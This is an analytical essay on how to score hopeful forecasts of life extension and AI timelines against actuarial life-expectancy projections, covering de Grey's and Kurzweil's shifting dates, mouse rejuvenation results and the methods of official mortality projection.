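# Judging forecasts of transformative technology made by communities that hope for it: longevity and AI compared

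## What is being forecast, by whom, and how can it be scored?

Forecasts of a new technology often come from people who want it. Enthusiasts for life extension (the effort to slow or reverse human ageing) and for artificial intelligence (AI) have named dates for some large change, and outsiders have to decide how far to discount those dates. One common response is to discount them heavily and trust official figures instead. Judging that response means checking both groups' forecasts against what happened, which takes some preparation because enthusiasts and officials mostly forecast different things.

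The futurist Ray Kurzweil expects that around 2032 medical progress will start to add a year or more of healthy life with each calendar year. *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (Gefen, 2026) reports that he still expects people to die of accidents, violence and infections. The actuaries of the US Social Security Administration, who estimate what public pensions will cost, project that US life expectancy at birth will rise from 78.9 years in 2026 to 81.7 in 2056 (Bye, Morgan and Morris, 2026, *Unisex Life Expectancy at Birth and Age 65*). The Congressional Budget Office's *The Demographic Outlook* (2026) projects 82.3 years for 2056.

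Kurzweil forecasts the date of an event, while the actuaries forecast an average for a particular year. The forecasts are related, because if treatments that defeat ageing were widely available from 2032, death rates in 2056 would be far below anything the actuaries assume. But the actuaries' figure for 2056 could easily be off by two years for reasons unrelated to Kurzweil's date.

### Life expectancy, lifespan and escape velocity

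The figure of 81.7 is a *period life expectancy*, the average length of life if one year's death rates applied for a whole lifetime. It does not describe the 35-year-old. *Cohort life expectancy* is the average length of life of people born in the same year, and it includes later changes in death rates.

Britain's Office for National Statistics explains the difference between period and cohort life expectancy with an imaginary woman, Chloe, who is 26 in 2026. Her period figure uses the 2026 death rates for women of 26, 27 and every later age, which gives her 58.0 more years. Her cohort figure uses the rate for women of 26 in 2026, 27 in 2027, 28 in 2028 and so on. Because the statisticians expect death rates to keep falling, this gives her 62.6 more years, 4.6 more than the period figure. The American of 35 should also use the cohort figure. Bye and colleagues project that people who reach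 65 in 2056 will live another 22.3 years on average, which takes them past 87.

Period forecasts can be scored much sooner than cohort forecasts. Statisticians can check a period figure for 2056 within a few years of that date. The Office for National Statistics notes that a cohort figure becomes final only when the whole cohort has died, which for babies born in 2056 will be well into the next century. Comparing a cohort forecast with a period outcome would also add a false error of several years, since the two measures differ by 5.4 years for American babies born in 2026.

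*Maximum lifespan* is the greatest verified age at death, which for humans is 122 years. Because it is one person's record, the average lifespan can rise for decades without changing it. Biologists disagree about whether a fixed limit exists, with many estimates near 150 years. Steele (2026) sensibly sets that dispute aside in *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)* before asking how soon lives might get much longer.

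Kurzweil's 2032 date is for *longevity escape velocity*, the point at which medicine adds more than one year of remaining life expectancy per calendar year. The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025) credits the phrase to the biological theorist Aubrey de Grey, whose *Escape Velocity* (2004) works out roughly what it requires. At the ages when most people die, the risk of death rises by about 10% with each year of age. Suppose a woman of 80 has a 5% chance of dying within the year. Without medical progress, her risk at 81 would be 5.5%. If medicine cut death rates at every age by 10% during that year, her risk would stay at about 5%. Larger cuts, repeated every year, would make her risk fall as she aged.

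The *mortality improvement rate*, the yearly percentage fall in death rates, puts the two forecasts on one scale. Escape velocity requires about 10% a year. The Social Security Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026), the source of the assumptions behind the actuaries' figures, projects that death rates will fall by about 0.73% a year between 2025 and 2100, compared with 1.00% a year from 1900 to 2024. Kurzweil's forecast therefore requires death rates to fall nearly fourteen times as fast as the Trustees project.

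Whether escape velocity has been reached depends on the exact wording of its definition. Steele describes it as life expectancy rising by more than one year per year. By that definition, the United States reached it in 2022, when period life expectancy at birth rose from 76.3 to 77.4 years as the country recovered from the Covid-19 pandemic, even though nobody had stopped ageing. A usable test has to measure the remaining years of life of people who are already old, and the gains have to last longer than a rebound. dw2blog's *How likely is it that longevity escape velocity (LEV) will be achieved* takes escape velocity by 2040 to mean, among other things, that people aged 65 in 2050 will generally be healthier than they were at 50. That can at least be checked once someone has decided how to measure health.

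An *AI timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, but forecasters often don't define that level clearly. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Can the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), points out that the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* predicted artificial general intelligence for 2027 without defining it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and practised forecasters, defined it as AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost. Its panel's median date was 2050. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. The 23-year gap between 2027 and 2050 reflects both disagreement about the pace of progress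 and a difference in milestones.

### Four groups and their stakes

Life-extension advocates forecast dates for breakthroughs, and they have money at stake. National Geographic describes how some of the world's richest people have funded anti-ageing start-ups, and advocates' own organisations need donors. The notes to McCormack's interview with de Grey, who gives even odds of escape velocity within 12 to 15 years, include a donation link for the LEV Foundation. *Lifetime and world-time in accelerated medicine* argues that the main reward is the consolation of placing the breakthrough within one's own lifetime. If that is right, advocates get much of the benefit when they make the forecast and face any consequences of being wrong decades later.

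Actuaries forecast death rates by age and sex, often for 75 years ahead, and life expectancy is a summary of those rates. If they underestimate life expectancy, a pension scheme runs short of money; if they overestimate it, the scheme looks more expensive than it is, which may lead to unnecessary benefit cuts. Longer lives increase what a fund must pay out, so in the Social Security Trustees' "more optimistic" scenario, death rates fall by only 0.25% a year. An actuary who hoped the fund would stay solvent would lean towards forecasting shorter lives.

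Academic demographers forecast much the same quantities by a different method. Waldron's *Literature Review of Long-Term Mortality Projections* (2005), written for the Social Security Administration, found that most demographers fit a trend line and treat deviations from it as chance, while most actuaries ask what caused past gains and whether those causes will recur. American death rates at 65 and over fell by 1.78% a year from 1968 to 1982, then by only 0.47% a year to 2000. Social Security's actuaries attributed the faster decline to the one-time expansion of public health insurance for the old and the poor. A panel advising the Trustees in 2003, for which the demographer John Wilmoth made the mortality recommendations, interpreted the same years as fluctuation around a long-run average. The Trustees, following the actuaries, assumed a future decline of 0.68% a year at those ages, while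 the panel recommended 0.90%.

The contrast is one of degree, because the panel also used judgement when it chose 1950 to 2000 as the period to extrapolate. A survey that Waldron reports points the same way. On average, 29 actuaries expected death rates for older men to fall by 0.64% a year and demographers expected 0.82%, but only four demographers answered. Demographers have little money at stake, but they presumably risk their reputation and a favoured method. Waldron left out the biomedical researchers who predict enormous gains because she considered them too speculative, so her comparison includes no advocates.

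The people who forecast AI timelines are a much more mixed group. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares AI company leaders, AI researchers, the general public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting geopolitical events). Company leaders raise money on the prospect of the technology and gain from forecasting an early date. "Hopeful" is a poor description of some other forecasters, such as Lifland and colleagues, who rushed out their forecast for 2027 because they considered the matter urgent.

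### Scoring a forecast

The basic measure is the *signed error*, the forecast minus the outcome. If someone predicts an event for 2032 and it happens in 2050, the error is −18 years, meaning the forecast was too early. For a life expectancy, a negative error means the forecast was too low. A negative error therefore indicates optimism about the technology when the forecast is a date, but pessimism when it is a life expectancy, so "too early" or "too low" is safer than "too optimistic".

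An average of signed errors can hide misses because errors in opposite directions cancel. In Waldron's table of past official projections, the Trustees' 1980 forecast of life expectancy at birth in 2000 was 1.2 years too low for men and 1.8 years too high for women. The average signed error is only +0.3 years, although the average size of the errors is 1.5 years. *Horizon*, the time between making a forecast and the date it names, also matters, since a forecast for 2000 is easier to make in 1999 than in 1980. Forecasters who revise their dates need a separate score for each version. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. A judge who scored only the last version before the event would be giving the forecaster credit for information that wasn't available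 when the earlier versions were made.

Many forecasts are given as probabilities, and these can be tested for *calibration*. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance will happen. Checking this takes many forecasts. If only five out of ten such events happen, the forecaster looks overconfident, but even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see five or fewer happen about 15% of the time.

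The *Brier score* grades a single forecast by the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A 50% forecast, like de Grey's, scores 0.25 either way, so its score is informative only when compared with another forecaster's. A sceptic who gave escape velocity a 1% chance of arriving in time would score 0.0001 if it did not and 0.98 if it did.

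Scoring a forecast requires an outcome, but many of the most interesting forecasts are *open*, meaning that their date has not arrived. Leaving them out biases the result. Until the event happens, every forecast whose date has passed was too early, and we cannot tell which forecasts were too late.

In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would show adult human intelligence. Muehlhauser (2016) reports their answers in a study of past AI forecasts written for the Open Philanthropy Project.

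| Answer in 1972 | Share of respondents | Status at the end of 1992 | Status at the end of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 20 years | 27% | Wrong | Wrong |
| In 20 to 50 years | 32% | Open | Wrong |
| In more than 50 years | 42% | Open | Right |

For thirty years, counting only expired deadlines would have given a failure rate of 100%, although nearly three quarters of the respondents had not named a date that early. Once the last bracket could be scored, the rate fell to just under 60%. The group did lean early, but by much less than the 100% rate implied.

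The remedy is to pick one date and ask what probability each forecaster had given to the event happening by then. In 1992 a respondent who had answered "more than 50 years" deserved credit for that, with no need to wait until 2022. (The 1972 respondents apparently gave no probabilities, so nobody can work out Brier scores for them.)

Current scorecards have the same problem. As of September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its eleven forecasts, one as a hit and four as misses, a 20% success rate. The six open forecasts could bring the final rate anywhere from 9% to 64%. Scoring forecasts only as hits or misses also ignores the size of the error. Todd found that what AI company leaders expected within six months tended to happen within six to eighteen months, so a strict judge could count nearly all of those forecasts as misses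 even if none was more than a year late.

A *conditional forecast* is void if its condition is not met, and should then be scored as neither a hit nor a miss. In 2004, for example, de Grey gave a high probability of dramatic life extension in middle-aged mice within ten years, provided that research received perhaps $100 million a year. A judge should still count void forecasts, because a forecaster whose conditions are never met has no track record. Someone who thinks a result is 90% likely with funding and close to impossible without it, and that funding is 20% likely, should give the public an overall probability of about 18%. If a forecaster's headline date omits the condition, the judge should score it as an unconditional forecast.

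Official bodies attach conditions too. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) insists that its figures are "projections and not forecasts", correct only if its assumptions hold. De Grey's condition was about money, which is separate from the biology he was forecasting. But the ONS's main assumption, that death rates at most ages will eventually fall by 1.1% a year, is the forecast itself. Excusing the ONS whenever death rates fall at some other pace would excuse every error it could make. The Social Security Trustees also warn that their estimates are "not specific predictions", but they call their middle scenario their best estimate, so it can be scored by how far it was too high or too low.

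## How have life-extension advocates' forecasts turned out?

Aubrey de Grey has put dates and odds on escape velocity since 2004 and has revised them several times. His dates for humans are all still in the future, but several of his dates for a preliminary result in mice have passed without that result. His argument for these dates rests partly on arithmetic and partly on uncertain assumptions about biology, and the mouse record is evidence only about the assumptions.

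### The argument for escape velocity

The fullest early version is a 2005 lecture, printed as de Grey (2006), *Modest and dramatic human life extension*. Its premise is that living damages the body. De Grey sorts the damage into seven kinds, including lost cells, cells that have turned toxic, cancer-causing mutations, and waste that builds up inside and between cells. He argues that the body copes until roughly the middle of life, after which the damage causes disease. Removing the damage should therefore postpone disease, even if nobody fully understands the chemistry that produced it.

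De Grey estimated that if a woman of 60 with about 25 years left had treatments that removed about half of each kind of damage in her body, she would become biologically 15 to 20 years younger and then age at about half the usual speed. She would be 90 before her body returned to its condition at 60. By then researchers would have had 30 years to improve the treatments. Better ones would make her younger again, and the cycle would repeat. He concluded that people who benefited fully from the first treatments would live more than 1,000 years on average.

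Much of this is arithmetic. If a treatment makes people biologically 15 years younger and they lose half a year of that gain each year, the gain lasts 30 years. If each new generation of treatments arrives before the gains from the last one run out, biological age never rises above its starting point. The figure of 1,000 years is also arithmetic, since people who faced a constant 0.1% risk of death each year would live 1,000 years on average. De Grey calculated in 2004 that if death rates kept falling by 10% a year, as escape velocity requires, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

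De Grey's forecast depends on uncertain assumptions. One is that only seven kinds of damage matter. He accepts that other mutations accumulate, but thinks they do so too slowly to cause trouble until people live several times as long as they do now. Another is that all seven repairs will work. According to *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation*, an account of a mouse study by LEV Foundation, the charity where he directs research, any kind of damage left unrepaired would kill at the usual age. Needing all seven repairs makes even odds a demanding forecast. If each repair independently had a 90% chance of being ready by some date, the chance of having all seven would be only 48%.

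The last bet is that each round of improvement takes less than 30 years. In the 2005 lecture, de Grey called this "virtually certain" because aircraft, computers and the control of infectious disease all improved steadily after the first breakthrough. But a year later, in a talk to an AI conference transcribed as de Grey (2007), *Longevity Escape Velocity and the Singularity*, he said that flight had advanced from the Wright brothers to supersonic airliners and then stalled because people couldn't be bothered to go further. He also expects the damage left over from the first round to be harder to repair. His case for the later rounds therefore depends on public enthusiasm lasting for decades.

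### Twenty years of dates

In 2004 de Grey thought effective human treatments were at least 25 years away and might take 100. In his 2005 lecture he gave even odds of the first treatments within about 25 years, and in the 2006 talk he gave even odds of escape velocity within 25 to 30. Ten years later he told *The Actuary*, the actuarial profession's magazine, that escape velocity was 20 to 25 years off. Fight Aging!, a news site run by supporters of the research, reprinted the interview in *The Actuarial Press Interviews Aubrey de Grey*. According to the site's *Reporting on the Longevity Leaders Conference*, he cut his estimate from 20 years to 18 in February 2019.

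Aubrey de Grey named 2036 on Twitter in 2021. He gave a range of 12 to 15 years in a 2024 interview quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Optimism on the Timeline for Extending Human Lifespans by 20 Years*, and again in Lifeboat Foundation's *Aubrey de Grey — The BIG 2025 Interview*. In Extrapolate's podcast interview *How We End Aging in 15 Years*, available by March 2026, he said about 15 years.

His nearer milestone is *robust mouse rejuvenation*, a large gain in the lifespan of ordinary mice first treated in middle age. He expects it to convince the public that ageing is treatable and to bring in money for human research. The 2004 paper gave it a high probability within ten years, and in the 2005 lecture he said it might take as little as a decade. In late 2015 he gave it seven to ten years, as a reader of Fight Aging! recalled. By 2025 he was promising it within three years if the funding came.

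| Stated | Escape velocity, even odds | Target date | Mouse milestone | Target date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | At least 25 years, perhaps 100 (no odds) | 2029 or later | 10 years | 2014 |
| 2005 | About 25 years (first treatments only) | 2030 | As little as 10 years | 2015 |
| 2006 | 25–30 years | 2031–2036 | | |
| 2015–16 | 20–25 years | 2036–2041 | 7–10 years | 2022–2025 |
| 2019 | 18 years | 2037 | | |
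| 2021 | 15 years | 2036 | | |
| 2024 | 12–15 years | 2036–2039 | | |
| 2025 | 12–15 years | 2037–2040 | 3 years | 2028 |
| By March 2026 | About 15 years | About 2041 | | |

Every forecast for humans in the table is still unresolved. Between 2006 and 2026 the target date moved from the early or middle 2030s to about 2041. That is a slip of roughly seven years, compared with twenty for a technology that is always 20 years away, but it was uneven. From 2006 to 2016 the date moved back by about half a year per year. It then held steady or moved slightly earlier until 2021. Since 2021 the target has stayed about 15 years away, so the date has moved back about as fast as time has passed.

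Fight Aging! reported the 2019 cut to 18 years as growing optimism, because new evidence suggested that the kinds of damage affect one another, so repairing one might ease the rest. But 18 years from 2019 is 2037, the same year a 20-year forecast made in 2017 would have given. A shorter horizon can look like progress, but the predicted date moves earlier only if the horizon shrinks by more than a year each year.

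Forecasters sometimes have good reason to push a date back. Suppose that in 2006 de Grey had privately given escape velocity a 20% chance of arriving by 2026. When 2026 came without it, he should have moved his even-odds date to the year by which he had originally given it a 60% chance of arriving, even if he had learned nothing else. A forecaster who never moved the date would be ignoring evidence. An outsider should worry more if the date keeps receding while the forecaster reports that research is going better than expected.

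The milestone has also become easier in one respect, which a comparison of dates alone would miss. In 2005 the first treatments had to provide 30 extra years of healthy life, but by 2024 de Grey thought escape velocity would be within reach once medicines postponed ageing by around 20 years. The 2004 paper had also used 20 years, so the requirement rose before it fell.

De Grey deserves credit for giving odds and for repeating that there is at least a 10% chance of waiting another century. Popular accounts don't always make these odds clear. The Good Men Project quotes him as saying that "we will reach longevity escape velocity within 12 to 15 years" and gives the 10% a few sentences later, so a reader who stops at the first sentence would take the forecast as a promise.

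The first of his forecasts for humans falls due in 2030 and looks very unlikely to come true. No treatment for ageing has ever passed rigorous testing and won approval, as Leslie (2026) reports in *U.S. agency will devote $144 million to studies that slow aging*. Even a successful treatment would be hard to recognise by then, because its effect on human lifespan would take ten to twenty years to show, by the estimate of the editor of Fight Aging!.

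### The mouse record

Mice live about two and a half years, so a failure to reach the mouse milestone can become clear quickly. The 2004 paper originally set the goal of trebling the remaining life of long-lived mice that had already reached two-thirds of their normal lifespan. For a strain that lives 30 months, that means starting treatment at 20 months and adding another 20 months of life. The LEV Foundation now aims to add 12 months to both average and maximum lifespan with treatment that starts at 18 months, which would double the remaining life instead of trebling it.

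The foundation's first attempt used 1,000 mice aged about 19 months, split into ten groups of 50 males and ten of 50 females. Different groups received different combinations of four treatments: rapamycin (a drug that alters metabolism), a *senolytic* (a drug meant to kill cells that have stopped dividing and turned harmful), a gene therapy to lengthen the protective ends of chromosomes, and stem cells from young donors. Some control mice received sham treatments, in case the handling shortened their lives.

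The last mouse died on 12 February 2025. In *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation*, a log of the study, de Grey (2025) called the result a "qualified win". Mice that received all four treatments outlived the controls on average, but the oldest survivors did not live dramatically longer than usual, so the study missed the maximum-lifespan half of the target. In December 2025, LEV Foundation's *Progress at LEVF* said the four treatments had been "insufficient to attain RMR", its abbreviation for the mouse milestone.

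The differences between groups are more informative about de Grey's theory than the overall result. Among females, rapamycin alone did nearly as well as all four treatments together. Females that received the other three treatments without rapamycin kept up with the best groups for about a year, then died off rapidly and were the first female group to die out. This is a poor result for de Grey's argument, which depends on repairing damage, because rapamycin works by changing metabolism. The results for males supported the argument more, because the full combination beat rapamycin alone over most of the survival curve.

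LEV Foundation attributes the results to damage building up again after a single round of repair, so its next study will use eight treatments and repeat them. It also suspects that the senolytic broke down in the gut, which would mean the study never properly tested it. Both explanations are reasonable, but the foundation offered them after seeing the results. The next study will be a fairer test.

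Other laboratories have found that combining treatments can help, which gives the general strategy some independent support. Gkioni, Nespital and colleagues (2025), in *The geroprotectors trametinib and rapamycin combine additively to extend mouse healthspan*, found that the two drugs together did more than either alone. In *Lifespan benefits for the combination of rapamycin plus acarbose and for captopril*, male mice given rapamycin and acarbose, a diabetes drug, outlived males from earlier trials that had received only rapamycin. Females gained nothing from adding acarbose, much as in the foundation's study.

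None of this comes close to the milestone. Peto, Floyd and colleagues (2025), in *The rodent aging interventions database (RAID)*, gathered 121 studies, published up to October 2022, in which an intervention had lengthened the lives of mice or rats. De Grey is a co-author. The largest gain, 930 days, came from feeding rats a form of carbon dissolved in olive oil, and nobody had replicated it. Nine of the ten most effective interventions involved eating less or interfering with growth hormone.

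Leaving those aside, the largest average gains in lifespan were 270 days in females and 360 in males, from a genetic change present at birth. Rapamycin with acarbose, started at nine months of age, added 239 days in females and 263 in males. The milestone requires about 365 days from treatment that starts at 18 months. The database probably overstates the field's progress, because it leaves out experiments that failed. De Grey, in *The Mouse That Could Change Everything*, agrees that no treatment begun in middle age has come close to adding a full year in normal mice, and estimates that rapamycin adds perhaps three or four months.

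The 2004 mouse forecast named 2014, but the result had still not arrived in 2026, so the forecast was at least 12 years too early. The 2015 forecast has also missed its range. The mouse result was supposed to come before treatments for people. In 2005 de Grey allowed 15 to 20 years between the two, but his recent dates allow only about 9 to 13. The human date has slipped less than the mouse date mainly because this gap has shrunk.

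There is some reason for it to shrink. Senolytics were already in human trials by 2019, and in April 2026, according to National Geographic, an ophthalmologist injected an experimental treatment meant to reset old cells into the eye of a man with glaucoma. That test is still a long way from repairing seven kinds of damage throughout the body.

### Did the money fail to come?

Advocates explain the missed dates by saying that their forecasts assumed funding of about $100 million a year, which never came. The editor of Fight Aging! gave this reply in 2016 when a reader complained that the defeat of ageing had been 25 years away for at least a decade. The editor added that progress elsewhere had since reduced the amount needed.

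If the test is money for de Grey's own programme, the advocates are right that the funding fell short, and the rule for conditional forecasts makes his 2004 mouse forecast void. In 2019 a reader of Fight Aging! put the income of de Grey's research charity at the time, the SENS Research Foundation, at $4–5 million a year, about a twentieth of what de Grey had asked for. The mouse study cost $3 million, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Rapamycin, mTert, HSCT, Senolytic First Robust Rejuvenation Trial*. Its successor needs about $5 million, and its planned start has slipped from the second half of 2025 to the middle of 2026. An application for a European Union grant failed because it scored 3.75 out of 5 for excellence and needed 4. The LEV Foundation also has frozen tissue samples that it can't afford to analyse.

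The wider field had far more money. The New Yorker lists Jeff Bezos, Yuri Milner and Sam Altman among those who have funded anti-ageing research, and CBN's *The Architect of Longevity* describes billions flowing into longevity companies. In February 2026 an American government agency awarded up to $144 million in contracts for clinical studies of drugs against ageing, more than de Grey's original budget for one year. Much of this money paid for approaches he considers unpromising, and his condition was "adequate and focused funding". But the reader who complained in 2016 rightly pointed out that CRISPR, the gene-editing technique, was developed with money from outside his programme and removed an obstacle he had named in 2003. If outside discoveries can help the programme, outside spending should count for something when judging whether the condition was met.

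The mouse study did receive funding. LEV Foundation says of the next study that "funding is the only remaining bottleneck", but the difficulties it reports with the first include a toxic drug formulation, a stem-cell procedure that stressed the mice, and treatments that did less than earlier publications had suggested. More money would have helped with these problems, and $100 million a year might have produced better treatments to combine, but it would not have made the four available treatments work better.

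De Grey's larger fault is how he has used the funding condition. By 2016 he had twelve years of evidence that $100 million a year was not coming. A forecast that still assumes this funding is useful to donors because it shows what their money might buy, but he seldom also gives the overall odds, which account for the chance that the funding never comes.

De Grey's public claims may also differ from his private opinion. Readers of Fight Aging! discussed a 2018 interview in which the biologist Judith Campisi, an adviser to his foundation, said that he wore "two hats" and, when talking to scientists, did not really believe that anyone would live to 1,000. This is one colleague's impression, and it concerns that number rather than his dates. Campisi also noted that removing harmful old cells from mice raised their median lifespan but not their maximum, which is close to what the foundation's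 own study found a few years later.

### Kurzweil's dates and older hopes

Kurzweil has also pushed back his forecast by less time than has passed since he made it. In 2018 he expected escape velocity in 10 to 12 years, or 2028 to 2030. In *The Economist* in 2024, he gave 2029 to 2035, and by July 2026 he gave about 2032. The middle of his range moved back three years over those eight years. None of his dates or de Grey's has passed yet, but Kurzweil's earliest, 2028, is about two years away.

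The timetable for drug trials makes Kurzweil's date of 2032 hard to believe. Rentosertib, a drug that the company Insilico discovered with the help of AI, is in the last stage of trials for a lung disease. Its developers used *ageing clocks*, programs that estimate a person's biological age from proteins, and found that patients taking the drug appeared to have grown biologically younger by up to six years. Insilico's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, told the Wall Street Journal that proving the drug works against ageing would take a decade, even if it wins approval (Negrin Ochoa, 2026, *Insilico's Co-CEO Has Big Hopes*). On that schedule, proof for one of the most advanced candidates would come around 2036, four years after Kurzweil expects a set of such treatments to have outpaced ageing.

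Advocates who bet on single mechanisms have a poor record. When de Grey reviewed antioxidants in 2005, after half a century of research, he found that no study had yet made treated mice live longer than some laboratory strains do naturally. Contrary Research's *the anti aging therapeutics boom* (2026), written for investors, counts telomerase, an enzyme that maintains the ends of chromosomes, among several waves of enthusiasm that ended in clinical disappointment. These hopes had no deadlines, so we can't measure how early or late they were, but they do show how often promising mechanisms failed to become treatments.

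De Grey responds to this history, and to the demographer Jay Olshansky's jibe that everyone who ever fought ageing is dead, by saying that every difficult technology fails repeatedly until it first succeeds. But a technology that will never work also fails repeatedly, so repeated failure doesn't show whether life extension will eventually succeed. De Grey also says that past cases give no reliable measure of how far off success is. If so, they don't support an estimate of 25 years any better than one of 100. He defends his estimates instead by arguing that experts owe the public a guess, with its uncertainty stated, when so many lives depend on the answer.

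### Forecasts that wait for AI

Kurzweil expects a break with this record because of AI. As Gefen explains Kurzweil's reasoning, laboratories test a limited number of molecules slowly, while AI systems could screen millions, find new drug targets and simulate biological processes. Medicine would then start to improve at the pace of computing. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, similarly argued in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biomedical progress into 5 to 10, and that this might double the human lifespan to about 150 years.

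Zhavoronkov, whose business uses AI to find drugs, calls the idea that doubled lifespans are close "absolute nonsense". He also says that no drug in the past 150 years has been clinically proven to extend life. The second claim is too strong. In a trial described in FoundMyFitness' *How AI Could Accelerate Longevity Research*, semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and obesity, reduced deaths from all causes over about 3.3 years among overweight people with heart disease. But that benefit was for patients with a particular illness, and it is very far from a doubling of lifespan.

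The stronger objection is that longevity researchers have less data than AI developers and must wait longer for results. Language models were trained on an enormous supply of text, and people can judge their answers in seconds. Nobody has comparable records of molecular changes in the human body over decades, and it takes years to see whether a treatment has worked. Animal studies only partly solve this. The LEV Foundation's mice were already middle-aged at the start, and the study still took two years. Better analysis would not have shortened it, because it had to run until the last mouse died.

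Optimists reply that AI could avoid waiting for so many deaths by running huge numbers of experiments on cells and short-lived animals at once, and by using ageing clocks to judge treatments within months. The reply has some force, because a clock needs slow validation only once, and researchers could then use it on every new drug. But validation means showing that people whose clocks run backwards after treatment live longer, and no one has shown that yet. Until someone does, a treatment could improve the clock without extending lifespan.

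Another possible reply is that people could take promising treatments without waiting for proof, so that escape velocity would arrive before anyone had measured it. Kurzweil has predicted something like this. Experience so far suggests that few people would take such treatments. For years, some clinics have offered a pair of senolytic drugs that had encouraging results in mice, but Fight Aging! notes that there has been no rush to use them and that the human trials remain few, small and slow.

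Even if the biological half of such a forecast is right, the date depends on when the AI arrives. Suppose lifespans double 5 to 10 years after some AI milestone. If the milestone is the superhuman AI researcher that Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027, the doubling would come between 2032 and 2037. If it is the artificial general intelligence that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects around 2050, the doubling would come between 2055 and 2060. An AI forecast that is too early makes the longevity forecast too early by the same number of years. Todd found that most people underestimated recent progress in AI, so a longevity forecast built on their timelines would instead be too late.

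The two parts can fail separately. If the AI has an even chance of arriving on schedule and the medicine has an even chance of following on schedule, the chance of both is one in four, although an early AI could make up for slow medicine. De Grey's original dates did not depend on when AI arrived. He told the 2006 conference that intelligent machines might speed up medicine, but that he was not qualified to judge when they would appear.

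A forecast of "ten years after powerful AI" also has no deadline until people agree that powerful AI exists, and they may argue about that for years. Kurzweil's forecast, by contrast, names a specific year, 2032.

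## How accurate have actuaries' official projections been?

Nearly all the dates life-extension advocates have predicted for humans are still in the future. But official bodies have published life expectancy projections for decades, and many of these can now be checked. Over a twenty-year horizon, they have typically been off by one to three years. For a long time most of the errors were underestimates, but since about 2011 some have been overestimates.

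### How officials build a projection

Life expectancy is a summary of death rates, so statisticians project death rates first. They need recent death rates, a starting rate of improvement, a long-run rate of improvement, and a path between the two.

The Social Security Administration's *The Long-Range Demographic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026) explains how the agency's actuaries project death rates. They sort deaths into 60 groups by five age bands, two sexes and six causes (cardiovascular disease, cancer, violence and accidents, respiratory disease, dementia, and everything else). For each group they fit a trend to death rates from 2009 to 2019 and from 2024, leaving out the worst pandemic years, and use its slope as the starting rate of improvement. Where the death rate from a cause has been rising, they carry forward only three quarters of the recent rate of increase.

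The Trustees use judgement to set the long-run rates, which apply from 2050. Among men aged 65 to 84, for example, death rates from cardiovascular disease fell by 2.5% a year from 1979 to 2024, but by only 0.8% a year over the last ten of those years. The Trustees assume a long-run decline of 1.9% a year, faster than the recent pace. Death rates from cancer in the same group recently fell by 2.0% a year, but the Trustees assume a slower long-run decline of 0.9%.

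Other bodies use simpler methods. The Congressional Budget Office assumes that the death rate of each five-year age group will change at its 2010–2019 pace until 2028, and then at the average pace of 1950 to 2019. Britain's Office for National Statistics consults an expert panel and applies one long-run rate of change at most ages from 2047. Each method depends heavily on which past years the forecaster treats as typical.

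### Trend lines and causes of death

The standard method of pure extrapolation is a model that Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter published in 1992:

ln m(x,t) = a(x) + b(x)k(t) + error

Here m(x,t) is the death rate at age x in year t, and ln is the natural logarithm. The term a(x) is the average log death rate at that age, which is much higher at 80 than at 30. The index k(t) describes the general level of mortality in year t and falls as health improves. The term b(x) measures how strongly the death rate at age x responds to changes in k(t).

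Statisticians make the b values add up to 1 and the k values add up to 0, because otherwise different sets of values, such as doubled b values with halved k values, would give the same results. They estimate all the terms from past data and then forecast only k. They usually assume that k changes by a fixed amount each year, plus a random shock, so the central forecast of k is a straight line. They estimate the fixed amount by dividing the total change in k between the first and last years of data by the number of years between them.

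Suppose k falls by 0.3 a year, and b is 0.05 at age 70 and 0.02 at age 90. The log death rate then falls by 0.015 a year at 70 and 0.006 at 90, so death rates fall by about 1.5% and 0.6% a year. If the risk of dying at 70 is 2% today, it will be about 1.5% in twenty years.

The model is attractive because a forecaster has only one number to project and needs no opinion about medicine. Oppers, Chikada and colleagues (2012) note in the *Global Financial Stability Report* of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that the model explained 93% of the variation in American death rates. But a good fit to the past doesn't guarantee a good forecast. The model also holds the relative pace of improvement at different ages constant. In reality, infant and child mortality fell fastest in the early twentieth century, and in recent decades death rates in many rich countries have fallen fastest among the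 old.

Projecting deaths by cause lets a forecaster use information that a trend line leaves out. If deaths from heart disease fell partly because people gave up smoking, for example, further gains from quitting will shrink as fewer smokers remain. But the forecaster must also predict smoking, obesity, new drugs and health spending.

Projecting each cause of death separately also tends to make the fall in the total death rate slow down, simply because of arithmetic. Suppose one disease causes half of all deaths and its death rate falls by 2% a year, while the rate for everything else stays constant. The total death rate falls by 1% in the first year. After 35 years the disease causes a third of deaths, so the total falls by less than 0.7% a year, even though the disease's own death rate is still falling by 2% a year.

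Changes in how doctors record deaths also complicate projections. American death rates from dementia rose by about 7% a year between 1979 and 2024. Extending that trend for 75 years would not be sensible, and the Trustees assume a small decline instead. In Britain, better recognition explains part of dementia's growing prominence, according to *Calibrating tomorrow* (2026), a paper by the Government Actuary's Department, which advises the British government on pensions.

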